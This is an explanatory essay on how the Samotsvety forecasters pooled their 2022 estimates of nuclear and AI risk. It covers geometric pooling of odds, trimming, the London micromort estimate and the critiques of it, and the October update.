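# How the Samotsvety forecasters pooled their 2022 estimates of nuclear and AI risk

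## The group and its pooling rule

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting tournament later renamed INFER. According to Samotsvety (2022), the founders then invited people with strong records on other forecasting sites, mostly Good Judgment Open. They added a few more through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that the team came first in the tournament in 2020 and 2021. Its relative scores, where lower is better, were −0.912 against the runner-up's −0.062 in 2020, and −3.259 against −0.889 in 2021. On Good Judgment Open, the members who list a Brier score, a measure of squared error, had between 63% and 82% of the median forecaster's error. In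 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the team had won by an "absolutely obscene margin". Vox, in a passage reprinted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, reported that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to the group.

In 2022 the group published three sets of risk estimates on the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism community. The first, *Samotsvety nuclear risk forecasts March 2022* (2022), put a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion over the next month at 24 micromorts, or 24 chances in a million. In September eleven members estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In October seven forecasters revised the nuclear numbers as the war in Ukraine grew more dangerous. For all of these headline figures, the group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took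 the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.

### Odds, means and trimming

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, o = p/(1−p). A 20% chance is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. To get back to a probability, compute p = o/(1+o). The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

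Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary average:

ln(pooled odds) = (ln o₁ + ln o₂ + … + ln oₙ) / n

Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the scale has no lower limit.

The alternatives are simpler. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasts. The median is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two when the number is even. Samotsvety trims by dropping the highest and the lowest forecast before pooling.

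Suppose three people estimate a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, which multiply to 1/891. The cube root of that is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 9.4%. If the first person said 0.001% instead, the pooled estimate would fall to about 1.0%.

| Pooling rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.001%, 10%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 20.3% | 20.0% |
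| Median | 10% | 10% |

When one person out of three went from "very unlikely" to "basically impossible", the geometric figure fell ninefold, while the other two figures hardly moved. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric figure zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a comparison of pooling rules for language models, explicitly adopts this as a convention. A group that pools this way therefore has a good reason to trim extreme forecasts.

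With only three forecasters, trimming leaves the middle estimate, which is the median. With five, it leaves three estimates to pool. If the five estimates are 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the geometric mean of all five odds gives 1.9%, and trimming first gives 6.1%. If the lowest estimate were one in a billion instead, the untrimmed figure would fall to 0.3% and the trimmed one would stay at 6.1%.

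The highest and lowest forecasts still affect the pooled estimate through their presence, though not their exact values. Samotsvety (2022) illustrated this in October with the numbers 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1000. Trimming leaves 1, 10 and 100, whose geometric mean is 10. Deleting the 0.1 before trimming makes 1 the lowest entry, so it is trimmed too and the geometric mean rises to 31.6.

### The case for geometric odds

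In a footnote to the March estimate, Samotsvety cited a 2021 EA Forum post by Jaime Sevilla, who later became director of the research group Epoch AI, to justify its choice. Sevilla asks the reader to imagine an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information who gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider instead says 0.01%, a much stronger claim, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, so it loses the insider's extra information. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

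Sevilla also had empirical support from a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which compared pooling methods on the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean and the median, but worse than some more complex methods. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the geometric and arithmetic rules. However, its forecasts were between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules give similar answers. In Sevilla's own simulations, the rules typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when forecasts ran from 10% to 90%, and by up to 18 points when they ran from 0.7% to 99.2%.

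A Forum reader then tested the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. With every forecaster weighted equally, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Their logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes more heavily, were 0.409, 0.417 and 0.438 (lower is better on both). Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than switching rules did, lowering the geometric mean's logarithmic score from 0.409 to 0.370.

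This is decent evidence for a default rule, but it comes from a different kind of problem. The typical Metaculus question in the test had 78 forecasters, while Samotsvety had between seven and eleven. Metaculus also did not accept probabilities below 1%, as Samotsvety noted, so the comparison leaves out forecasts like 0.001%, on which the rules disagree most.

The theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it satisfies a property called external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives and everyone agrees how strong it is, the group gets the same result whether it pools first and then updates the pooled figure, or each person updates first and the group then pools. The order makes no difference because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which multiplies the geometric mean by that factor too. For example, suppose two people give 10% and 50%, and the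 evidence multiplies odds by 9. Pooling first gives 25%, which updates to 75%. Updating first gives 50% and 90%, which pool to 75%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 79% if the group pools first and 70% if it updates first.

Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023), describe a second property of geometric odds. Each way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of pooling them, which guarantees the biggest improvement over trusting a forecaster picked at random. For the logarithmic score, that method is geometric odds. With the earlier forecasts of 10% and 50%, picking one at random gives an average logarithmic loss of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. The pooled forecast of 25% gives a loss of 1.386 or 0.288, about 0.11 lower in either case.

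Neyman and Roughgarden say the rule is sensible if the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, so that forecast should outweigh a colleague's uninformed 50%. The rule pools the two to about 3%. But if a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then happens, the pooled estimate will be too low as well. The rule's accuracy therefore depends on whether very low forecasts come from knowledge or from overconfidence, and most of the arguments on the Forum were about this.

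### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Dissolving AI risk parameter uncertainty in AI future* later recalled that the pushback against Sevilla came especially from Toby Ord, a philosopher known for work on existential risk. Ord imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a holiday rental collapses on a given night. One says 50% and the other says 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, which sounds safe. Ord thinks you shouldn't stay there that night, and the arithmetic mean of 25% supports his judgment.

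Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, replied that competent forecasters would almost never disagree this badly, and that if they did, either one of them had seen something decisive or something had gone very wrong. He conceded that the arithmetic mean would be safer with experts who can be catastrophically wrong. Ord answered that scientific experts fairly often go wrong in this way, by reporting a model's output of, say, 10⁻¹² without allowing for the chance that the model is mistaken. Ord seems right about experts in general. Sempere's reply is more convincing for a hand-picked group with a track record, although a record on ordinary tournament questions is weak evidence of skill at one-in-a-million forecasts.

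Ord also asked what the pooled probability would be used for. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 500 with a probability that two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, which is better than the certain 10. Geometric pooling gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. If the second expert's estimate were 0.0000001%, geometric pooling would still favor the certain 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord found this crazy, given that one of the two experts still says 10%. The issue matters for Samotsvety because the group multiplied its London figure by remaining life expectancy to judge whether people should leave the city. Sevilla answered that a group should settle on its best probability first and then use that one number for every purpose.

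Both sides agree that the arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Each forecast then has an equal chance of being the true one, so the pooled probability is their average. In a similar example from another commenter, three equally trusted sources put an organisation's risk of closing at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 0.1%, low enough to ignore, while the arithmetic mean gives 3.4%.

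In a second post, also from 2021, Sevilla gave a version of this exception, recommending an average of the probabilities when the inputs come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, someone might estimate when transformative AI will arrive by assuming that it grows out of today's language models, and then again by assuming that it comes from emulated brains. These estimates describe different scenarios, so it makes no sense to treat them as two opinions about the same one. The geometric mean of odds is for pooling the estimates of people who have each already weighed all the scenarios. On a later page of risk estimates, Samotsvety used its own rule, giving the best model's probability where a good model existed and the geometric mean of odds where the risk called for more subjective judgment.

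The most thorough criticism of the geometric mean of odds is Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Mennen takes three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give one event 50% and the other two 25%, and each favours a different event. By symmetry, the pooled answer should be a third for each event. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.4%. Commenters replied that one can rescale the numbers to sum to 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of A then depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C, which seems correct. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, a philosophers' guide to the method, openly accept this dependence and define the geometric pool only relative to a chosen list of possibilities. The problem isn't visible in a plain yes/no question, such as whether a bomb hits London.

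Mennen's other points are more relevant to Samotsvety's situation. Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no lower limit, so one unreliable person can move a geometric pool as far as they like. A commenter replied with the opposite case, in which one person distorts the arithmetic mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, and tickets look worth buying. Another commenter suggested a trimmed median there. Trimming handles both cases, as long as there is only one such person at each end.

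Mennen also argued that averaging log-odds did better on Metaculus because it tends to give more extreme answers than averaging probabilities, and the Metaculus crowd had been underconfident. Any rule that made the answers more extreme would therefore have scored better. Sevilla tested this on 899 questions, weighting recent forecasts more heavily and making each rule's answers more extreme by whatever amount gave the best score. The gap in logarithmic score shrank from 0.022 to 0.005, which seems to support Mennen's explanation, though averaging log-odds still scored better.

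### Extremizing, and why Samotsvety left it out

That outward push is known as extremizing. It multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the pooled figure towards 0% or 100%. The rationale is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, and averaging gives the combined evidence too little weight. Pettigrew and Weisberg show this with a coin. Two people start with the same beliefs about its bias, then one sees 70 heads in 100 flips and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. Pooling their beliefs about the bias geometrically gives what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100. The full evidence is 100 heads in 200, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the flips. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists conditions under which the plain geometric pool is exactly right, including when both forecasters are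 repeating the same evidence.

For rare events, the direction of the push matters a great deal. Multiplying the log-odds of a 1 in 10,000 risk by 1.5 turns it into 1 in a million. An example from Mennen shows that the push can go the wrong way, because the right direction depends on the base rate. Two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%.

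Sevilla's more complex method, from a third post in 2021, tries to respect this by pushing away from a baseline:

pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

Here b is the log-odds of the base rate and d is a factor that rises with the number of forecasters towards √3, about 1.73. The factor comes from a theoretical result by Neyman and Roughgarden, which assumes that each additional forecast adds less than the one before. On the 899 Metaculus questions the method scored 0.340, against 0.370 for plain geometric odds. But the base rate it used, 36% "yes" answers, came from the same questions. Neyman also cautioned that people should ultimately choose the factor from data. It's also hard to choose a base rate for a nuclear strike on London.

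Samotsvety stayed with the plain version. The group wrote in its March footnote that it did not yet fully understand the newer method and thought it more prone to overfitting, where a setting tuned on old questions may fail on new ones. Some members found it more elegant to pool deviations from the base rate, but that approach had been tested less. Two papers support this caution. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises extremizing as an ad hoc fix prone to overfitting, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds cases where the pooled figure should move the other way, towards the middle.

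### What research finds about trimming

Most research on trimming concerns a different operation from Samotsvety's. Researchers usually start with whole distributions, say for next month's deaths from a disease, and average them arithmetically. When the forecasters disagree about the centre, the average is too spread out, or underconfident. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), dropping the forecasts with the highest and lowest centres narrows the result and helps against underconfidence, while dropping the ones in the middle widens it and helps against overconfidence. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) likewise cites theoretical work in which cutting the outer forecasts helps when their centres are far apart.

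Little of this applies to a geometric pool of single probabilities, where the danger is one forecast close to zero and the width of a distribution is irrelevant. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) describes a method closer to Samotsvety's. Its algorithm removes forecasters who are more likely to make bad forecasts and is also designed to keep the remaining pool diverse. Samotsvety's rule removes forecasts based only on their position, so it will drop the best-informed person's forecast if it is the highest or lowest.

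Recent tests mostly pool repeated runs of AI forecasting systems. The closest match to Samotsvety's trimming is in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which took ten forecasts per question and dropped the smallest and the largest. The trimmed mean had an error of 0.1142, the plain mean 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, against 0.1182 for a single forecast. Pooling clearly helped, but the choice among these rules made almost no difference. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities, though it did handle one kind of failure better. When four runs give about 95% and a fifth breaks down and gives a forecast near the middle of the scale, the arithmetic mean drops by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds mean by about 4. This is the reverse of the surveyor problem, because here the good forecasts are the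 extreme ones.

There is little evidence on how best to pool forecasts of rare events. *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction* (2025) pools the members of a weather ensemble to predict extreme events, using a mean that lies between the average and the maximum. This mean gives more weight to the members that predict an extreme event, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives more weight to the forecasters who are most sure that nothing will happen. Weather forecasters can check their choice of pooling rule against a long record of past extremes, but nobody can do that for a nuclear strike on London. To find out whether a forecast of 1 in 10,000 was ten times too high, a forecaster would need the outcomes of tens of thousands of comparable questions.

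## The March 2022 estimate of dying in a nuclear strike on London

### Four steps to 24 micromorts

Between 6 and 10 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion over the next month. Five of them (Eli Lifland, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere, Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro) belonged to Samotsvety. The other three, Gregory Lewis, Daniel Filan and a forecaster known as belikewater, were outsiders with good track records. Samotsvety wanted to know whether people and organisations should leave major cities, and picked London because it seemed to be at high risk and many effective altruists live there (Samotsvety, 2022).

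The question resolves as 0 if no bomb hits London. If one does, it resolves as the share of Londoners who die, reduced by the share of reasonable people who would have left after seeing warning signs. The estimate is therefore for a fairly alert resident who is willing to leave. The group borrowed most of this setup from an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton and split the question into four steps, each assuming the one before:

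- NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange that kills at least one person within the month: 0.067%
- London is hit: 18%
- an informed resident fails to get out beforehand: 25%
- someone still in London dies: 78%

Multiplying these rounded figures gives 23.5 in a million, and the published number is 24 micromorts. For someone with 50 years (438,000 hours) left to live, that is an expected loss of about 10 hours. *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022), the newsletter version of the post, compared this to 6% of a month's working time. The group thought most people would lose more than that to the hassle and missed work of moving away, so it did not recommend leaving. It put the risk at 12 to 16 micromorts for San Francisco and most other big cities.

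Hilton's estimate was about ten times the group's. According to the group, Hilton put the chance of a nuclear exchange at about four times their figure, and the chance of dying in London after one at about twice theirs.

### What dropping the extremes did

The estimate of 24 micromorts excludes the highest and lowest forecasts, and the remaining ones range from 7 to 61. A footnote gives an estimate of 3.1 micromorts with all forecasts included, and these range from 0.0001 to 112.5. Excluding the extremes therefore raised the estimate almost eightfold.

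Very low forecasts caused nearly all of that change. The highest forecast is less than five times the headline estimate, while the lowest is 240,000 times smaller than it. A month in London would reduce life expectancy by about two days under the highest forecast and by a fraction of a second under the lowest.

The published ranges also imply that the arithmetic mean of all eight forecasts is between 26 and 53 micromorts. One forecast is practically zero, one is 7, one is 61, one is 112.5, and the other four lie between 7 and 61. In this case, trimming brought the geometric mean fairly close to the arithmetic mean, and the untrimmed geometric mean differs most from the other two.

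The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) later cited the eight forecasts, which it said spanned seven orders of magnitude, as evidence of how much good forecasters disagree. It put the highest at 0.02%, or 200 micromorts, which is above the 112.5 in the group's footnote. By the footnote's numbers, the spread is about six orders of magnitude.

A comment by Sempere shows that the group trimmed the estimates for each step separately. Sempere had given London only a 5% chance of being hit after a nuclear exchange, partly because missile defences might intercept the attack. A reader objected that London has no such defences and that American interceptors could do little against Russian missiles. Sempere raised the estimate to 8–10%, but noted that the headline figure stayed the same because the group had already dropped the 5% as the lowest answer at that step. Sempere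 added that if the objection led the other forecasters to raise their estimates by about 20%, the headline figure might rise from 24 to 30.

Trimming each step separately can remove different forecasters at different steps. Suppose three forecasters split a risk into two steps. One says 1% and then 50%, another says 10% and 10%, and the last says 50% and then 1%. Their overall estimates are 0.5%, 1% and 0.5%, so trimming the overall estimates leaves 0.5%. Trimming each step leaves 10% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. A forecaster may have a good reason for pairing a low answer with a high one, such as believing that a nuclear exchange is very unlikely but would almost certainly be all-out if it happened. Trimming by step can remove one of those answers and keep the other.

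The published numbers fit this account. If the group had trimmed and pooled whole forecasts, restoring the two extremes would give (24⁶ × 0.0001 × 112.5)^(1/8), or about 6.2 micromorts, twice the published 3.1. Filan, who wrote up a separate analysis, estimated about 100 micromorts. That is above the 7 to 61 range, so Filan's was presumably the highest overall forecast, though some of Filan's answers to individual steps may still have counted toward the pooled estimate.

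### Was it an ordinary month?

Readers' main objection was that the first step looked too low. One asked why the chance of nuclear war was only 0.034%, which seemed right for an average month, when this month was obviously more dangerous. The reader guessed the true risk was ten or even a hundred times higher. A member of the team answered that one forecaster had been "really low" on this step, which was one reason the team dropped the extreme estimates. The 0.034% was therefore probably the pooled figure with every forecaster included, about half of the 0.067% used for the headline estimate.

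The team also pointed out that the question covered only NATO and Russia, so a bomb dropped in Ukraine would not count by itself. Yagudin argued more generally that if a share q of all months are as bad as March 2022, and each carries a risk R, those months alone contribute q × R to the average monthly risk r, so R cannot be more than r/q. For March 2022 to be a hundred times riskier than average, at most 1 in 100 months could be like it. Yagudin thought a reasonable forecaster would have given a serious worsening in Ukraine a chance of more than 10%, which limits the increase to about tenfold. The reader found this convincing and lowered the estimate.

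The reader and one of the forecasters still disagreed about the average risk. The reader thought there had been at least a 50% chance of nuclear war over the last 70 years, given all the close calls. That is about 1% a year, or 0.08% a month, so 0.067% does look like the risk in an ordinary month. The forecaster instead started from 0.1% a year and multiplied by ten for the crisis, which also comes to about 0.08% a month. The forecaster's figure for a very dangerous month was therefore about the same as the reader's figure for an average one, and the reader still thought the figure for March should be substantially higher.

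Sempere's model used Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. With no such war since 1953, the rule gives a chance of 1/71, or 1.4%, a year. Sempere halved the monthly equivalent, to 0.06%, because the rule tends to overestimate. The reader preferred to compare the crisis with the Cuban missile crisis and a few similar episodes, while the team thought it was closer to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan or the Russian invasion of Georgia. Another commenter used researcher Anders Sandberg's argument that if the world has had many near misses and no nuclear war, the near misses were probably not as near as they looked.

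The team also offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that there would be no nuclear exchange within the month. Those stakes break even at a 6.25% chance of an exchange, slightly below the 6.7% that a hundredfold underestimate would imply. To make the bet workable, the side that doubted the catastrophe would pay in advance, and the other side would repay with interest if the world survived. The reader replied that a hundredfold had only been an upper bound and asked about odds for a tenfold error instead. The month passed without a nuclear exchange, which was the likely outcome even at a 6.7% chance.

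### The expected-value objection

Lifland took the possibility of a large error seriously. Compared with what a hundred excellent forecasters might conclude after a thousand hours each, Lifland thought there was about a 25% chance that the estimate was at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. A commenter pointed out what follows. If X is the published risk, the expected risk is

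0.75 × X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X = 7.75X

That would make the risk 186 micromorts, or more than three days of life lost. Most of the total comes from the 5% chance of a hundredfold error.

Lifland called this a great point and said that the group should perhaps have reported the mean of such a distribution. After reading Yagudin's argument about base rates, however, Lifland cut the chances to about 10% and 0.5%. The same method then gives a multiplier of about 2.4, which Lifland lowered to roughly 2 to allow for the chance that the estimate was too high. The corrected figure would be around 50 micromorts.

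The dispute between geometric and arithmetic pooling also applies to how one person averages over several possibilities. The geometric mean of Lifland's original possibilities is a multiplier of 10^0.20 × 100^0.05, or 2.0, while the arithmetic mean is 7.75. For someone deciding whether to leave London, the arithmetic mean seems right, because only one of the possibilities is true. Whether it should have changed the headline estimate depends on what the forecasters meant by their numbers. A forecaster who has already allowed for being badly wrong has done this averaging, so correcting for it again would count the same doubt twice. Lifland's reply suggests that at least some of the forecasters gave best guesses without making that allowance.

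### Peter Scoblic's review

A few weeks later, J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear strategy specialist at the think tank New America, reviewed the estimate step by step and arrived at 370 micromorts, about 15 times the original figure.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| London is hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Resident fails to escape | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
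| Resident dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

Scoblic estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange by starting from conventional war. He put the chance of fighting between NATO and Russia within a year at 5%, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%, partly after consulting nuclear experts. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, compared with the group's 0.8%. He also questioned the group's claim that "new de-escalation methods" had made the world safer since the Cold War. The group had linked that phrase to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963.

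The estimates differ most on the probability that London would be hit. Scoblic argued that 18% implies confidence that leaders can control a nuclear war once it has started. Strategists have debated whether they can since the beginning of the Cold War without settling the question. Russian doctrine includes strikes on "administrative and political centers", and London is an obvious one. Scoblic considered 50% a reasonable starting point, then raised the estimate to 65%.

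Yagudin and Sempere replied that not knowing the answer doesn't imply 50%. If there are four outcomes, such as an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a wider war, someone with no idea which is likelier would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that someone could make escalation look as unlikely as they wanted by listing many kinds of contained war. He's right that the probability depends on how the outcomes are divided, but this is equally true of his own 50%.

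Yagudin and Sempere said that two factors together "bridge the order of magnitude" between the estimates. One was the chance of escaping before a strike. They argued that their readers were unusually careful and that many had decided in advance what would make them leave, so the group's 25% chance of failing to escape was reasonable for them. They said this explained a factor of about 3 and brought Scoblic's estimate within the range of their own forecasts. Replacing Scoblic's 70% with 25% lowers his total from 370 to 132 micromorts, still slightly above the published maximum of 112.5. Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), agreed that escape was a "fake disagreement", since the answer depends on who is trying to leave. He halved Scoblic's figure to allow for this, which left an eightfold gap, and thought the real dispute was about escalation.

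The other factor was the method of pooling estimates. The group had compared its first step with an estimate by Luisa Rodríguez for Rethink Priorities (2019), which put the chance of a US–Russia nuclear war at 0.38% a year. Yagudin and Sempere objected that Rodríguez had used an arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%. They said the difference in method could account for a further factor of 1.5 to 3.

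Both numbers are easy to reproduce, because only three inputs go into them:

- 0.9% from a model of accidental war based on near misses
- 0.24% from a survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01% from forecasters with top records at the company Good Judgment

The arithmetic mean of the three figures is 0.38%, and their geometric mean is 0.13%. Rodríguez wrote that formal Bayesian updating would have been better than a simple average, but that there had not been time for it.

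The re-pooled figure depends heavily on the lowest input. Rodríguez first used 0.02% for the Good Judgment forecast, then corrected it to 0.01% after finding a mistake. The correction moved the arithmetic mean from 0.39% to 0.38%, but would have moved the geometric mean from 0.16% to 0.13%. The inputs also measure different things. The model covers only accidental war, and the Good Judgment figure is the chance that a nuclear attack kills someone in Russia before 2021. Samotsvety's full rule, which includes trimming, would leave only the expert survey's 0.24%, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 rather than 3.

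Even if 0.13% is the better baseline, it can't explain much of the gap. Scoblic based his estimate for the exchange on the chance of conventional war, so re-pooling Rodríguez's sample doesn't directly change it. The two sides were also only a factor of 1.5 apart on that step. Dividing Scoblic's figure by 3 would put him at about 0.035% a month, half the group's estimate. If he accepted the group's numbers for the exchange and escape, he would still be at about 87 micromorts, 3.6 times the group's headline figure, because they disagreed about the risk to London.

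Scoblic kept his position on escalation but softened some others. He said the point about the geometric mean would move his estimate of nuclear war "down a bit", and admitted he had not looked closely at how Rodríguez arrived at 0.38%. He had read the escape question as asking who could get out after a nuclear war had begun. He expected better odds for people who planned to leave earlier, though he wondered how many would follow their plans and stay away for months.

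### An estimate in between

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, worked through similar steps and estimated the risk of death over the next month at about 0.01%, or 100 micromorts. He noted that this was between the two earlier estimates, which made him a little suspicious of himself.

Mowshowitz was, however, close to Samotsvety on escalation, the main dispute between the other two. He gave Russia a 0.85% chance of using a nuclear weapon first within a year, against the group's 0.8% for an exchange, and gave such use a 23% chance of becoming an attempt at all-out nuclear war. He gave a resident a 50% chance of not getting out, which was between the other two estimates. He thought that someone who stayed but knew where to shelter had a 50% chance of dying. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.05% a year. The same calculation with Samotsvety's yearly figures gives 0.028%, less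 than a twofold difference. The rest of the gap comes from timing, because Mowshowitz expected the danger to be greatest early on and so put about a fifth of the year's risk into the first month.

### How readers used the number

Scoblic disliked the units as well as the estimate. He wrote that measuring nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours "trivializes the apocalypse" by comparing it to a short daily nap. He was 95% sure that policymakers would not take such forecasts seriously, and he worried that if they did, a figure like 0.067% might persuade them to ignore the danger. A reader replied that the post was not meant for policymakers. The reader said it had helped them advise friends and family, because hours of life are easy to weigh against the cost of renting somewhere else for a month. This seems a fair defence of the unit for the decision the group had in mind, although it leaves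 out everything a nuclear war would do to people outside London.

Scoblic and Mandel (2022), in an opinion piece for CNN, reported that the forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023. Samotsvety corrected this on its list of press mentions, saying that 0.8% was the yearly probability of any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. Multiplying this by the group's 18% chance that such an exchange would reach London gives about 0.14% for a strike on the city. Samotsvety also misreported a forecast of Scoblic's. In October, it described his 5% chance of a conventional war within a year as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month.

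Other readers used the estimate as the group intended. One in the UK, who had spent part of the week buying supplies and planning where to shelter, wrote that the hard part was not knowing whether the risk was 1%, which would mean leaving at once, or 0.001%, which would mean not worrying. A grantmaker recommended paying the forecasters retroactively through the Future Fund, then a large effective altruist funder. The grantmaker knew several very busy people who would otherwise have each spent at least an hour working out whether to leave their cities, and also valued the post for giving experts something specific to dispute.

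## The October 2022 nuclear update and its pooling error

In early October 2022, after Russia had announced a partial mobilisation and annexed more Ukrainian territory, seven forecasters updated the March estimate. This time Samotsvety (2022) published every forecaster's answer to every question, so anyone can recompute the pooled figures and try other pooling rules.

The group also changed the steps. In March the first step had been a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. By October the main worry was that Russia would use a small nuclear weapon in Ukraine and that the conflict would then spread, so the new steps were:

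- Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month
- nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within a month of that
- a nuclear weapon hits London within a month of the first one used outside Ukraine

Each step has its own month, so the whole sequence can take up to three.

### The seven forecasts

The letters in this table stand for the seven forecasters, in the order of the published lists, which appears to be the same for every question. The fifth column shows the product of each person's three answers. The last column shows their direct estimates, from a separate question, of the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in October by any route.

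| Forecaster | Use in Ukraine | Spread beyond Ukraine | London | Steps multiplied | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 15% | 40% | 1.6% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 9% | 15% | 0.054% | 0.056% |
| C | 2% | 0.13% | 99.85% | 0.0026% | 0.125% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.001% | 5% | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% |
| E | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.0018% | 0.014% |
| F | 8% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.0048% | 0.12% |
| G | 7% | 5% | 50% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
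| Published pooled figure | 5.3% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.019% | 0.066% |

For the first step, the rule drops A's 27% and D's 0.1%. The other five forecasts have odds of 0.0204, 0.0417, 0.0753, 0.0870 and 0.0989. Their product is 0.00000055. The fifth root of that is 0.0560, which converts to a probability of 5.3%.

For the second step, dropping F's 30% and D's 0.001% leaves odds with a geometric mean of 0.0261, which is a probability of 2.5%. For the third, dropping C's 99.85% and F's 0.2% leaves odds with a geometric mean of 0.166, or 14%. Multiplying the three pooled probabilities gives 0.019% for London, which the group rounded to 0.02%. The same questions with a year allowed for each step gave 16%, 9.6% and 23%, or 0.36% for London.

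The forecasters' comments help explain why their answers were so far apart. One argued that a nuclear weapon would achieve little on a front of about 1,000 km with dispersed troops, and would alienate neutral countries such as India. But the same forecaster was uneasy about going too low, citing a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open not to go below 5% if a decision depends on one person. Three of the seven went below 5%. This forecaster also worried about the later steps, because nobody knows how leaders would behave once someone had broken the nuclear taboo. Another recalled that forecasters had missed the invasion by relying too much on base rates and underestimating Putin's appetite for risk, and did not want to repeat the mistake.

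### The same forecasts under other rules

Samotsvety pooled the forecasters' estimates for each step and then multiplied the pooled estimates. A group could also multiply each forecaster's estimates first and then pool the seven results. The next table shows the London figure both ways.

| Rule | Use in Ukraine | Spread | London | Pool, then multiply | Multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
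| Geometric odds, trimmed | 5.3% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.019% | 0.012% |
| Geometric odds, untrimmed | 4.0% | 1.2% | 22% | 0.011% | 0.004% |
| Median | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0.053% | 0.005% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.2% | 8.6% | 30% | 0.21% | 0.27% |

The highest London figure is about 65 times the lowest, although both are based on the same forecasts. Most of this difference comes from the two later steps. For nuclear use in Ukraine, the highest pooled figure is only about twice the lowest.

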